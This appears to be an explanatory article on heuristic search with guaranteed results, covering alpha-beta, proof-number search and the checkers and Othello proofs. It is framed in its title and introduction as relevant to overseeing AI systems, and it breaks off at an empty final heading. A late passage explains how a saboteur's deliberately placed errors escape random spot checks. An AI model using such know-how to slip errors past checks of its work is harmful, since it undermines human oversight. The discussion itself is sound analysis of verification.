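# Search guided by fallible heuristics with guaranteed results, from game solving to AI oversight

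## How a search can use guesses without depending on them

Heuristic search is the part of computer science that deals with problems that have far more possible answers than any program could examine. A heuristic is a rule or a learned model that estimates which possibilities are promising, and it may be wrong. Chess programs use heuristics to choose their moves, and they occasionally lose a game because of a bad estimate. A program that solves a game must meet a stricter standard, because its result has to hold against every possible opponent. Such programs still use heuristics heavily, but only to decide what to examine next. They derive the answer from steps they have proved.

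Satisfiability solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true) and programs that write mathematical proofs divide the work in much the same way. Some researchers have proposed the same division for overseeing AI systems whose judgment nobody can guarantee. Games are the easiest place to start, because their rules are exact and a tree with four leaves is enough to show which guesses can do harm.

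### Game trees and what it means to solve a game

The games in question have two players who move in turn, hide nothing from each other and want opposite outcomes. Chess, checkers, Othello and Go all qualify. A game tree starts from one position, the root, and has a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every reply to each of those moves, and so on down to the leaves, where the game is over and the rules fix the score. The scores then travel back up. A position where the first player is to move takes the highest score among the positions one move further on, and a position where the opponent is to move takes the lowest. Hsu (2025), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, a set of lecture notes, writes the rule as two functions that call each other:

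F(p) = max{G(p₁), …, G(p_b)} when the first player is to move

G(p) = min{F(p₁), …, F(p_b)} when the opponent is to move

Here p₁ to p_b are the positions reached by the b legal moves from p, and at a leaf both functions return the score. The value computed at the root is its minimax value. If every branch runs to the end of the game, this is also the game-theoretic value, the outcome when both sides play perfectly.

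A tournament program needs a move that is probably best, while a solver needs one it can prove is best, as Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues note in *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*.

*Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) distinguishes three levels of solved game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the value of the starting position, even if we don't know how to achieve it. The standard example is Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides. It cannot end in a draw and an extra move never hurts, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but this argument doesn't show what the strategy is. A game is weakly solved if we have a strategy that achieves the value from the starting position, and strongly solved if we have one for every legal position, as we do for tic-tac-toe. Allis also requires a weak or strong solution to run on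 reasonable resources, roughly a good computer and several minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, because searching the whole tree is a strategy that works given unlimited time.

A weak solution is the usual goal, though it may not exploit an opponent's mistakes. For example, a program with a weak solution of tic-tac-toe never loses, but it may only draw against an opponent who blunders. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (Čížek, Balko and Schmid, 2025) lists Connect Four, go-moku, checkers and Othello among the solved games.

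### One good move, every reply

A weak solution needs only part of the game tree. To show that the first player wins, a program needs one good move wherever the first player is to move and an answer to every legal reply by the opponent. The part of the tree made up of just these moves and replies, with a win for the first player at every leaf, is a proof tree.

If a game always lasts six moves and every position has ten legal moves, the full tree has 10⁶ leaves. A proof tree has 10³, because it branches only at the opponent's three moves.

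In a proof tree, the search can guess which move to try for the first player, but it must cover every legal reply by the opponent. The first player's move can come from a formula, an opening book or a hunch, because if it works, the tree below it proves that it does. If it fails, the search has lost time and tries another. A proof that omits even one of the opponent's legal replies is incomplete, because that reply might refute the first player's plan.

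### Alpha-beta pruning on a tree with four leaves

Alpha-beta pruning computes the same value as a full minimax search and usually examines far fewer leaves. Several researchers invented it independently in the 1950s and 1960s, and *What About alpha-beta?* (McAllester, 2020) describes it as the cornerstone of chess programs until AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player.

Suppose the first player can choose move A or move B. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to scores of 3 and 5. After B, the replies lead to 2 and 9. The opponent picks the lower score each time, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. The first player therefore chooses A, and the root is worth 3.

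If the search takes A first, it examines the 3 and the 5 and establishes that A is worth 3. It then turns to B and examines the reply worth 2. The opponent can therefore hold B to 2 or less, while the first player can get 3 from A. The value of the remaining reply to B can't change the result, so the search skips it and returns 3 after examining three leaves.

If the search takes B first, it examines the 2 and the 9 and finds that B is worth 2. Under A, it then finds the reply worth 3, so A is worth at most 3. A could still beat B, so the search must also examine the 5. It returns 3 again, after examining four leaves.

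In deeper trees, the search passes two bounds down from position to position. Alpha is the score the first player can already secure somewhere above the current position, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold the first player to. Once a position's value can no longer fall between the two, its remaining branches cannot affect the root's value, so the search skips them. This reasoning does not depend on the order in which moves are searched. As Hsu notes, a tree has the same value under every search order, and only the number of cut-offs varies.

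### The same wrong guess, used three ways

A bad heuristic for this small tree might estimate A at 1 and B at 4, ranking the moves in the wrong order. How much damage this does depends entirely on how the program uses the estimates.

If the program uses these estimates to order the moves, it searches B before A and examines four leaves instead of three, but still returns 3. No estimate can do worse than that here, because the search either examines each move or proves that it cannot affect the result.

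The program may instead use the estimates as if they were values. It stops at A and B without looking at the replies, reports 4, and plays B, which is really worth 2. Chess programs do this wherever their search stops, because they don't have time to go further. A solver can do it too, as long as it treats the estimates as placeholders. Kishimoto and colleagues describe one way to distinguish estimates from proven values: a win for the first player scores +∞, a finished game without a win scores −∞, and estimates for undecided positions lie in between. If the root scores +∞, that score can only have come from finished games, so the win is proved. If the root's score is finite, the result is still unproved. The solution of checkers relied on provisional values like these, which later searches replaced with proofs.

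The program may instead use the estimates to discard moves. It drops A as hopeless, searches B thoroughly and wrongly returns 2. This error is harder to notice than a bad placeholder, because every leaf the program examined had an exact score and the search finished.

The 2 is still useful as a lower bound. *SSS∗ = α-β + TT* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) uses solution trees to bound the true value. A tree with one move for the first player and all the replies gives a lower bound, and a tree with all the first player's moves and one reply to each gives an upper bound. The search that dropped A has therefore shown correctly that the first player can get at least 2. Its only error is presenting this as the exact value. Dropping a reply is worse, because if the heuristic discards the opponent's reply worth 2, B appears to be worth 9 and the search returns 9, which is far more than the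 first player can get.

A program that only has to prove a win for the first player may discard that player's moves on a heuristic guess, at the risk of missing the win. But it may discard the opponent's replies only with a proof that they cannot change the result. Alpha-beta pruning also discards moves, and it is safe because such a proof justifies every cut-off.

### What good ordering is worth

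If order cannot affect the answer, it may seem a minor matter. Knuth and Moore showed in 1975 how much it affects the cost. In a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d moves, alpha-beta with perfect ordering examines

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. An exhaustive search examines b^d. With b = 10 and d = 6 that makes 1,999 leaves against 1,000,000. In the tree with moves A and B, where b and d are both 2, the formula gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, the count for the search that started with A.

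McAllester explains the formula by noting that the best possible alpha-beta tree is the union of one strategy for each player. The first player's strategy includes one move at each of that player's turns and every possible reply, and it shows that the value is at least v. The opponent's strategy includes every move by the first player and one reply to each, and it shows that the value is at most v. In the example, each strategy has 1,000 leaves. They share only the leaf that the game reaches when both players follow their strategies, so the formula subtracts one to avoid counting it twice.

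Knuth and Moore proved that no algorithm, however good its heuristic, can compute the root's value by examining fewer than 1,999 leaves, unless that value is the highest or lowest possible score. For any algorithm that computes the root's value correctly, the tree can be ordered so that alpha-beta examines only leaves that the other algorithm also examined. Even a perfect heuristic can therefore only reduce the work to the size of the proof. When the only question is whether the first player wins, one of the two strategies is enough, and the minimum in the example is 1,000 leaves.

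Real programs come close to perfect move ordering. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) measured three tournament programs: Chinook for checkers, Keyano for Othello and Phoenix for chess. Among deeply searched positions where a cut-off occurred, the first move tried was enough to cause it at a rate above 90 to 95 per cent. Much of this came from searching repeatedly to increasing depths. Each round stored its best moves in a transposition table, which holds results for positions already searched, and the next round tried those moves first. Near the leaves, where that help was missing, the rate fell to roughly 90 per cent, and to 75 per cent for Keyano. Most of the tree lies near the leaves, so there was still room to improve the ordering. At positions where no cut-off is possible, the order makes no difference because the search has to examine every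 move.

The same study found that the best move can take more searching than another move that is good enough. In chess, a string of checks that wins a queen leaves the opponent few legal replies, so it can produce a cut-off with a small tree, while a quiet move that would also suffice may need a much larger one. A program searching for a proof should therefore prefer the move that is easiest to prove sufficient.

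### Proof-number search

Proof-number search, which Allis developed with Maarten van der Meulen and Jaap van den Herik, uses this idea to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first player can force a win. Alpha-beta typically searches everything to a fixed depth, which works well when proofs are shallow. But the winning lines in go-moku (five in a row) and checkmate puzzles are often narrow and very deep. Proof-number solvers for shogi (Japanese chess) have found mates that take more than a thousand moves.

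The search gives every position a proof number and a disproof number. The proof number is a lower bound on how many more positions the search must settle as wins for the first player to prove that this position is also a win. The disproof number is the corresponding bound for proving that the first player cannot win.

| Position | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| Known win for the first player | 0 | ∞ |
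| Known not to be a win | ∞ | 0 |
| Not yet settled or expanded | 1 | 1 |
| Expanded, first player to move | smallest among the next positions | sum over the next positions |
| Expanded, opponent to move | sum over the next positions | smallest among the next positions |

The minimum and the sum reflect the asymmetry of the proof tree. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) explains that one proved move is enough where the first player chooses, so the minimum counts only the move that takes the least work to prove. Where the opponent chooses, every move needs a proof, so the sum adds up the work for all of them.

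Suppose the first player has two moves, X and Y. The opponent has three replies to X and two to Y, and the search has settled none of the five resulting positions. X has proof number 3, because the first player needs an answer to all three replies, and disproof number 1, because a single refutation is enough to defeat it. Y likewise has proof number 2 and disproof number 1. The root takes the smaller proof number, 2, and the sum of the disproof numbers, also 2. To choose which position to examine next, the search moves down from the root. At the first player's turn it follows the smallest proof number, which leads to Y. At the opponent's turn it follows the smallest disproof number. The two replies to Y are tied, so it can take either.

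If the search finds that the first player can win immediately after that reply, the reply's numbers become 0 and ∞. The proof numbers of Y and the root both drop to 1, and the search stays with Y. If the reply instead refutes Y, Y's numbers become ∞ and 0, the root's become 3 and 1, and the search moves to X. In *Proof-Number Search and its Variants*, van den Herik and Winands describe the strategy as growing the tree where the opposition is likely to be weakest.

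Allis showed that a search never has to choose between trying to prove a win and trying to disprove it, because any unsettled tree has at least one position, the most-proving node, that helps with both. A win there lowers the root's proof number by one, and a refutation there lowers the root's disproof number by one. The argument works upwards from the leaves. Where the opponent is to move, the smallest disproof goes through a single reply, while a proof has to cover every reply, including that one. So if the smallest proof and the smallest disproof share a position below that reply, they share it here too. Where the first player is to move, the same argument holds with proof and disproof exchanged.

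In its basic form the method uses no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. To add a heuristic, the program can start each unexamined position with an estimate of how hard it will be to settle, instead of a 1. Allis tried this on give-away chess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. With starting numbers based on how many legal moves a position had, the program visited 7,838 positions instead of 62,323. More recent solvers can take the estimate from a neural network that predicts the size of the proof, as the program in *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) does for a small-board variant of Go.

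Allis warned that such estimates break the assumptions behind the method, since a proof number that starts from a guess may no longer be a lower bound. The search may then waste effort, but it still cannot report a false win. The root is proved when its proof number reaches 0. Estimates for unsettled positions are always above 0, and no minimum or sum of positive numbers is 0, so only real wins can bring the root's number to 0.

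The search can reach a correct answer through a needlessly long proof. On one chess problem, Allis's search correctly found a forced win, but its mate took 114 moves where a mate in 4 existed. The attacker had been moving a piece around aimlessly while the defender had almost no moves to choose from, so each such line appeared to take little work to continue.

Basic proof-number search keeps the whole tree in memory, which severely limits its practical use. Nagai's depth-first variant, df-pn, avoids this by calculating in advance how long a choice will remain the right one. Kishimoto and colleagues give the example of a position where the first player is to move and the next positions have proof numbers 15, 6, 5, 2 and 8. The search goes to the position with 2, which remains the right choice, judging by proof numbers alone, until its number exceeds 5, the second-lowest. Df-pn therefore gives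 that branch a threshold of 6 and searches below it without updating anything higher up until the threshold is reached. A second threshold does the same for disproof numbers. The program then needs to store only the current line and its immediate alternatives, usually with a transposition table to limit repeated work. The method also scales to many processors. Čížek and colleagues combined the basic and depth-first forms on 1,024 cores, ran up to 332.9 times as fast as on a single core, and settled 42 new positions in Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game about joining dots.

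### Soundness, completeness and the trusted part

A procedure is sound if it never accepts a false result. It is complete if it accepts or finds every true result, given enough time. A procedure can have one property without the other, and for guided search it matters which one a mistake threatens. With unlimited memory, df-pn is complete on games where no position can recur. Where positions can recur, it may postpone examining a necessary position forever and so miss a proof that exists. This failure of completeness leaves a question unanswered but doesn't produce a wrong answer. Reusing stored results in such games can also threaten soundness, which has caused trouble in Go.

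The trusted part of a system is everything whose failure could make the reported result false. Allis's solution of go-moku shows how much can stay outside it. Go-moku is played on a 15 × 15 board, with more than 200 legal moves in an average position. Allis used his program, Victoria, to prove that Black, who moves first, wins. It combined proof-number search with a separate routine that searched for winning sequences of threats. The routine was deliberately incomplete: whenever the defender had a promising series of counter-threats, the routine counted them as successful without checking whether the attacker had an answer. It therefore missed some wins, but it was designed never to report a false one.

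The choice of Black's moves relied on guesswork throughout. Victoria considered only the ten moves that a crude scoring rule ranked highest. After the opening, it stopped searching any position in which Black was not already threatening to win. People chose several hundred of Black's moves by hand, many with the help of a book on the game. None of these choices could produce a false win for Black, but any of them could have made the program miss a real one, so a failed search would not have shown whether White can avoid losing.

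White's moves needed different treatment, because 200 replies per position were too many to search and using a heuristic to discard any of them could have made the result wrong. Allis's program first checked whether Black would have a winning sequence of threats if White passed. If so, it only had to examine White moves that interfered with that sequence, since every other move would lose to it. In principle, this proves that the discarded moves lose. But computing the exact set of interfering moves took too long, so the program computed a larger set that was supposed to contain it. Allis stated without proof that it did, citing tests as evidence, so the guarantee depended on an unproved claim.

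Allis then wrote a module to check the finished solution. For every position with Black to move, it confirmed that the solution contained a next position. For every position with White to move, it confirmed that every legal move, including those the search had discarded, either allowed Black a winning sequence of threats or led to another position in the solution. For the version of the game in which more than five in a row also wins, the solution held 138,790 positions, compared with 5.3 million in the search trees, so the module had far less to check.

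The module found gaps caused by badly timed computer crashes and human error, as well as a bug in the code that decided which of White's moves to discard. After repairs, the solution passed. Trusting the solution no longer required trusting the discarding code, the proof-number search or the eleven workstations that had run it, because the module would catch their mistakes. But the module used the same threat-finding routine as the original search, so both could have missed an error in that routine. Allis could only test the routine carefully against every type of counterplay that a defender might try.

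## Checkers: provisional guesses replaced by proofs

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and seven colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, as grandmasters had suspected for decades. They had weakly solved the game, so a program that follows their proof never loses, whichever colour it plays. The proof rests on a search of roughly 10¹⁴ positions, more than the team could store. Allis's go-moku solution held fewer than 140,000 positions, so he could check all of it with one module.

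The work grew out of Chinook, a checkers program that the University of Alberta started in 1989. Schaeffer and Lake (1996) reported in *Solving the Game of Checkers* that Chinook had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world. This record was not a proof. According to the university's *Project Milestones*, a first attempt at a proof failed in 1997 and a second began in 2004.

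Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Storing a value for each would take about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression. Searching only from the starting position would mean examining at least 10²¹ positions, an estimate the team considered unreasonably optimistic. The team therefore worked from both ends of the game.

### Databases, manager and solvers

The team worked back from the end of the game to compute the exact value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes the method, called retrograde analysis. Captured pieces never return, so the program can finish all positions with nine pieces before it starts on ten. A player who can capture must do so, and the program looks up the results of captures in the smaller databases. It then goes over the remaining positions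 repeatedly. It marks a position as a win if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. When a pass changes nothing, the positions still unmarked are draws. Some parts of the database needed more than 180 passes.

No heuristic affects these values. The forced-capture rule makes them unusually useful because it quickly reduces most lines of play to ten pieces.

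A program called the proof-tree manager worked forward from the starting position and kept the unfinished proof on disk. It used proof-number search to choose the positions most likely to advance the proof, several hundred at a time, and sent them to an average of 50 computers.

Each of those computers ran a solver made of two programs. First Chinook searched the position with alpha-beta, usually for about 15 seconds, and returned a score. If that didn't settle the position, a df-pn search spent up to 100 seconds looking for a proof. The solver could return a proven win, loss or draw, a partly proven result such as "at least a draw", or only Chinook's score. Partly proven results were often sufficient because, as *Partial Information Endgame Databases* points out, showing that a line is at least a draw doesn't require its exact value.

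Chinook's score also determined what the df-pn search tested first. If the side to move seemed to be winning, the search first tested whether that side could be losing. Ruling out a loss was usually easier than proving a win, and the team expected the proof to need only "at least a draw".

### Raising the threshold

Many positions in checkers look hopeless for one side, and proving each of them lost can take a great deal of searching. Much of that effort would be wasted, because the final proof might not need the position at all. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Solving Checkers*, describe how the manager put this work off. It gave such positions the provisional values "likely win" and "likely loss", based on Chinook's score and a threshold t:

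1. The manager treats every score above t as a win and every score below −t as a loss, even where it has no proof.
2. It completes a proof of the opening's value under that assumption.
3. It raises t. Proven values stay as they are, but some likely wins and losses now fall inside the threshold and become open questions again.
4. It sends those positions back to the solvers if the proof still needs them, and repairs the proof where the guesses were wrong.
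5. It repeats this until t is higher than any score Chinook can give. No position can then count as won or lost without a proof.

For the White Doctor, the first opening the team solved, t started at 125 and rose in steps of 5, on a scale where one checker is worth 100. A position scored at 142 would count as a likely win until t reached 145. If the proof still relied on that position then, the manager would have to search it further.

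The early rounds quickly produce an outline of the proof, and the later ones fill it in. The outline for the White Doctor took one month. Replacing its guesses with proofs and checking for bugs took most of the following year, even though human experts would have regarded the likely wins and losses as "game over". The losing side can delay the end by making terrible moves, such as giving away a checker for nothing, and the proof has to cover those moves too.

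In 1996, Schaeffer and Lake had proposed a more cautious treatment of unknown positions. When trying to show that a player could win or draw, their search would count every unproven position as a loss for that player, so any win or draw it returned would be valid immediately. The threshold method lacks this guarantee. A proof completed at t = 125 may be false, and the final proof is sound only if the manager has kept track of every guess and replaced all those that the proof uses. Chinook's scores can therefore be wrong without making the result wrong, but the manager's record of which values are only scores must be trusted.

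That record was wrong once. In August 2004 the team thought the White Doctor proof was complete, but an inspection showed that it was missing some positions where one side led by seven or more checkers. A side with that lead almost certainly wins, but nobody had proved those wins. The team reported correcting the mistake and finishing the remaining positions in January 2005. That month's notice in the University of Alberta's *Historical News* still called the proof tentative, acknowledged that some lines with huge material advantages ended before a proved win, and invited players to look for flaws.

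### A line of human play as the starting point

The team gave the manager one line of play for each opening, taken from the human literature and extending into the endgame databases. The manager solved the last position in the line, then the position one move earlier, and so on back to the opening. It repeated this at each threshold.

A game that Chinook lost in 1990 to Marion Tinsley, the world champion, shows why it helps to work backward from the end of a game. After Chinook's tenth move, Tinsley remarked, "You're going to regret that." Chinook resigned on move 36. Schaeffer and Lake later proved that the tenth move loses. They had the program prove that the position at move 36 was lost, then the one at move 35, and so on back through the game. Each search could stop when it reached a position that an earlier search had settled.

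The proof didn't need the human line, but Schaeffer and colleagues saw that without it, the prover spent considerable effort "flailing about" in search of the important moves. A bad line would also have slowed the search, but it wouldn't have made the proof wrong.

### What the wrong guesses cost

After the team had proved each opening, another program removed every position that the proof did not need. The solvers had made 15,123,711 searches in total, and the smallest proof tree the program extracted contained 3,301,807 positions. The solvers had therefore made about 4.6 searches for every one the proof needed, and about 78 per cent of the searches were unnecessary in hindsight. The ratio ranged from 2.3 to 5.2 for individual openings. These figures exclude any wasted effort within a search, which covered about ten million positions on average.

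Guesses also influenced which openings the team had to solve. Checkers players number the squares, so 12-16 is a move from square 12 to square 16, and Black moves first. To show that the game is a draw, the team had to prove that Black can secure a draw and that Black cannot do better:

| Black's first move | What the team proved | Openings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 09-13 | A draw, after examining all seven White replies | 7 |
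| 09-14, 10-14, 10-15, 11-15, 11-16 | At most a draw for Black, using one White reply to each | 5 |
| 12-16 | At most a draw for Black, using the reply 24-19 | 7 |

In the second row, each White reply forces Black to capture, so a single three-move opening covers it. White can also force a capture after 12-16 by playing 23-19, which leaves 16-23 as Black's only legal move. That one opening would have sufficed if White could draw, but human analysts considered the line winning for Black, and the team reached the same conclusion in its preliminary analysis. The team instead chose 24-19, which leaves Black seven moves, and solved all seven resulting openings. These openings took 893,545 searches in total, less than half the 1,969,641 required for the single opening after 11-16.

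If the analysts were wrong about 23-19, a proof with fewer openings exists and reaches the same conclusion about 12-16. If 24-19 had been the losing reply, the solvers would have failed to prove a draw there and the team would have had to try something else. The guess determined which proof the team found and how long it took, but a wrong guess couldn't have led the team to prove a draw where Black had a win.

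The team chose to solve the White Doctor opening first because it mattered to tournament players. Solving it took 14 months, but it isn't among the 19 openings in the final proof.

### How the team checked the result

The proof's correctness depends on the databases, the solvers' proofs and the manager's records, but not on Chinook's scores or the human line of play. It also depends on how the programs handle repeated positions, because a position's value can depend on the moves that led to it.

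Verifying the databases took about 40 per cent of the time spent building them. The program compared each new value with the values of the positions that could follow. A processor and a memory chip turned out to be faulty, and at least once a month a file changed while the team was copying it over the network. Checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents, caught the copying errors.

These checks could still miss errors. In 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice computed their own databases for positions with up to eight pieces, and the comparison exposed a few thousand wrong values in Chinook's databases, which had passed every verification test. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that data can be consistent and wrong. Suppose a program marks position P as a win for White because White can move to Q, and marks Q as lost for Black because Black's only move leads back to P. Each value follows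 correctly from the other, but the players would repeat these two moves indefinitely, so the true result is a draw.

Hurd and Haworth argue in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that a check should be independent as well as separate. Their example is a widely used set of chess endgame tables whose verification program shares 80 per cent of its code with the program that generates them. Allis's module similarly shared a routine with the search it checked.

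Ed Gilbert, an engineer who wrote a rival checkers program, had independently confirmed all the nine-piece databases and 30 per cent of the ten-piece databases by the time the team published its White Doctor proof. He told The Checker Maven's *10-Piece Endgame Database Now Available* that building a database of positions with up to five pieces a side took less than a year on home computers. The evidence that the solvers were correct was weaker. A different solver rechecked many of the White Doctor results, but it came from the same project. The team also compared the proof with 428 positions in a classic checkers book and found no disagreements, but the proof omitted some of those positions and gave only a bound for others.

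An outsider can't check the proof just by reading it. The team stored only the top of the tree, about 10⁷ positions, because the full tree would have taken many tens of terabytes. The solver has to search again for about two minutes to get from the end of each stored line to the databases. A copy of the University of Alberta's *World Man-Machine Checkers Champion* page from July 2026 marks both the proof and the database queries as disabled.

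Some later work requires readers to trust much less. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) proves first-player wins in a game about forming squares on a grid. Other programs helped in the search for the strategy, but the proof relies only on a checker written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The paper also proves in Lean that this checker is sound, so readers don't have to trust its method.

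### Random errors and chosen errors

The checkers team gave another reason to trust the result. Suppose a position 40 moves from the start, counting each player's moves separately, has the wrong value. The error affects the result only if it changes the value of every position along a path back to the start. At many of these positions, the player has another move that is just as good, so the error goes no further. The team concluded that the chance of such an error changing the value of checkers is "vanishingly small". For example, if an error had an independent 50% chance of surviving each of the 40 steps, about one in 10¹² would reach the start.

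This argument is reasonable for the value of the game, but weaker for the strategy. Suppose the proof wrongly lists a position as a draw when Black is losing. Checkers may still be a draw, because Black may have had a better move earlier, but a program that follows the proof won't play that move. The proof covers every White reply, so if the bad position is part of Black's strategy, an opponent who knows about the error can steer the game there every time and win.

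The argument also assumes that errors occur at random. A bug in a database can cause related errors in many branches, including the alternatives that would otherwise make a single error harmless. Forced captures weaken the argument further, because a position with only one legal move takes the value of the position that follows, so an error there passes through unchanged.

Someone who chooses where the errors fall can do much more damage than random errors would. In the four-leaf tree from the previous section, move A leads to scores of 3 and 5, move B leads to 2 and 9, and the root is worth 3. Changing the 9 to any other number doesn't affect the root, because the opponent can still hold B to at most 2. But a saboteur who changes the 2 to an 8 makes B look worth 8, which raises the root's value from 3 to 8.

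A saboteur of the checkers proof could also place an error at the third move, where the probability of an error surviving 40 steps is irrelevant. The claim that 09-14 doesn't win for Black rests on one three-move opening. If Black could win after 09-14, a single false "at most a draw" for that opening would hide the win.

Spot checks have the same weakness. Rechecking a random 1 per cent of the stored results would probably reveal a fault that affects thousands of them, but it would miss a single planted error 99 times out of 100. To rule out such an error, an independent program would have to recheck every result that the proof uses. At two minutes for each of the 3.3 million positions in the smallest proof tree, that would take 50 computers about three months, provided the program also had reliable databases.

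## Othello: predicted values treated as hypotheses to be proved

Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, 20 million times as many as checkers. In October 2023 Hiroki Takizawa, a researcher at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, announced a proof that Othello, like checkers, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Yamana (山名, 2024) writes that Othello players had long regarded the draw as almost certain, in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an explanatory article for the magazine of Japan's Information Processing Society.

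Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins. Every move fills a square, so a game has at most 60 moves and no position can recur. A solver therefore avoids the problems that repeated positions caused in checkers.

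Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program by Richard Delorme. Edax can estimate who is ahead and, given enough time, search to the end of the game. *Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a program its author helped write in the 1980s that could play perfectly from 14 moves before the end. Takizawa had Edax play perfectly from 36 moves before the end.

### Choosing what to prove

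Takizawa first listed every position with 50 empty squares, the number left after ten moves. He counted positions that were rotations or reflections of each other only once, and left out those where the player to move had to pass. That gave 2,958,551 positions. Edax scored each for ten seconds on one processor core, and spent longer on those that looked close to a draw. The ten-second searches alone would have taken a single core about 340 days.

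Takizawa used these scores as unproven predictions and looked for a small set that would settle the game if every prediction in it were true. To prove a draw, he needed two proof trees, one showing that Black can secure at least a draw and one showing the same for White. An algorithm used the scores to choose moves for the side securing the draw and selected 2,587 positions, fewer than one in a thousand of those scored. When scores were equal, it preferred positions that occur often in a French collection of 61,549 games played between 2001 and 2020.

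Takizawa then tried to prove each of the 2,587 predictions. If one had failed, he would have needed another way to complete that part of the proof, but all of them were true. This is little evidence about the other 2.95 million scores, because the algorithm had picked the positions that looked most useful for proving a draw.

### The loop at 36 empty squares

A position with 50 empty squares is still far too hard to solve directly, so Takizawa applied the same idea again. A search guided by estimates would cover the next 14 moves, and Edax would solve the last 36 exactly. Yamana infers the reason for this split from experience with Othello programs, which can solve roughly the last 36 moves given enough time and make very accurate estimates after ten moves. In between, the programs apparently could not make accurate predictions quickly, so Takizawa accepted rough ones for the time being.

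For each hypothesis, the procedure ran a loop:

1. Search down to the positions with 36 empty squares. Use the exact value of a position if it is known, and an estimate if it isn't.
2. List the positions whose exact values the proof still needs.
3. Have Edax solve those positions to the end of the game, and store the results.
4. Search again with the new values. Stop when the list is empty.

The four-leaf tree from the first section shows the effect of bad estimates. Move A leads to true scores of 3 and 5, and move B to 2 and 9. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first player can get at least 3, and the estimates are 1 and 6 after A and 4 and 7 after B. The first search finds B good enough and lists its two replies. Their exact scores are 2 and 9, so B fails. The second search rejects the hypothesis, but only because of the estimate of 1 under A, so it lists that position, whose exact score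 is 3. The third search relies on this 3 and on the estimate of 6, which an exact search corrects to 5. The fourth search confirms the hypothesis using exact scores alone. The program solved four positions when two would have been enough, but its answer is right.

The procedure kept exact values and estimates in separate tables, and the finished proof could use only the exact values. As with the checkers team's rising threshold, the proof's correctness depends on the program never treating an estimate as an exact value.

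Positions on a list don't depend on one another, so many processors can solve them at once. Yamana compares the method to APHID, a much older algorithm for parallel game search that also uses predictions and checks them later.

Edax solved 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, or about 582,000 for each hypothesis. By its own count, it searched roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, about 10,000 times as many as the checkers proof. It searched an average of a billion positions to solve each one. At the speed Takizawa measured, a single 3 GHz core would need about 28 seconds for an average position and more than 1,300 years for all of them.

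### Why the proof could not skip lopsided positions

Much of this work went into positions where Edax's estimates already clearly favored one side, because the proof, as in checkers, has to cover terrible replies too. Takizawa concluded that nobody could claim even a "pseudo-solution" by leaving out positions whose estimates exceed some threshold, though doing so would have removed a large part of the proof.

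Some of the lopsided positions also took Edax unexpectedly long to solve. Takizawa suggested that its evaluation function might make large, systematic errors on positions that rarely arise in real games, and that retraining it might help. Edax uses its estimates to decide which moves to try first, so a bad estimate can delay the cut-offs that make alpha-beta fast. But a long search doesn't show that the estimate had picked the wrong winner. In *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2026), a later paper on a smaller board, Takizawa again mentions the difference between positions in a proof and positions in competitive play, but says he did not measure its effect.

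### The doubt about Edax

Takizawa argued that hardware faults were unlikely to have changed the result, because most of the computation ran on machines with error-correcting memory and one wrong value would probably not have overturned the draw. This argument, like the checkers team's, covers only random faults. A flaw in Edax could affect many of the 1.5 billion solved positions in the same way.

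Edax was a specific worry because it was written to play Othello and uses a shortcut called ProbCut. ProbCut runs a shallow search and uses statistics from earlier searches to predict the result of a deeper one. If the prediction is far enough outside the range that matters, Edax skips the deeper search. This works well in play because shallow and deep scores usually agree in Othello. But a proof cannot rule out moves, including the opponent's replies, on a guess.

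The question came up in ernest's thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023) on TalkChess, a forum for people who write chess programs. Takizawa had written that he disabled "aspiration search" during the shallow stages of each solve. John Kominek took this as the assurance that Edax's unsafe shortcuts were off, but he did not find it convincing and wrote that the whole proof "hinges on it".

Delorme replied that aspiration search is safe. It starts with a narrow range of scores around the expected one and searches again if the true score lies outside, so a bad guess only slows the search. ProbCut is unsafe, but Delorme said that the standard version of Edax already turns it off in the last stage, when it solves a position. Delorme had tested the solver on thousands of positions from recorded games and was "pretty sure" it was correct.

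Delorme then read Takizawa's modified code and approved it. The paper's description had been misleading, because the new version never disables aspiration search. Before its final search, Edax runs a series of shallower ones to find promising moves. Takizawa often needed to know only whether a score was close to a draw, so he had Edax look for scores between −3 and +3. The standard program uses that narrow range in the shallow searches too, which can produce a poor move when a score falls outside it. Takizawa's version uses the full range from −64 to +64 in the shallow searches and narrows it only for the final one. Delorme found that the change reduced the number of positions searched by about 0.5 per cent on 37 test positions. Another programmer, syzygy, questioned whether so small a difference showed any gain in speed.

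This answers Kominek's objection as he stated it. Readers still have to trust that the final search keeps ProbCut off and doesn't treat scores left in the transposition table by earlier, less careful searches as proved, though it may use them to decide which move to try first. Delorme knows Edax better than anyone, but is not an independent checker of it. The tests used positions from recorded games, but the proof also depends on positions that such games hardly ever reach.

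### Whether anyone has rechecked it

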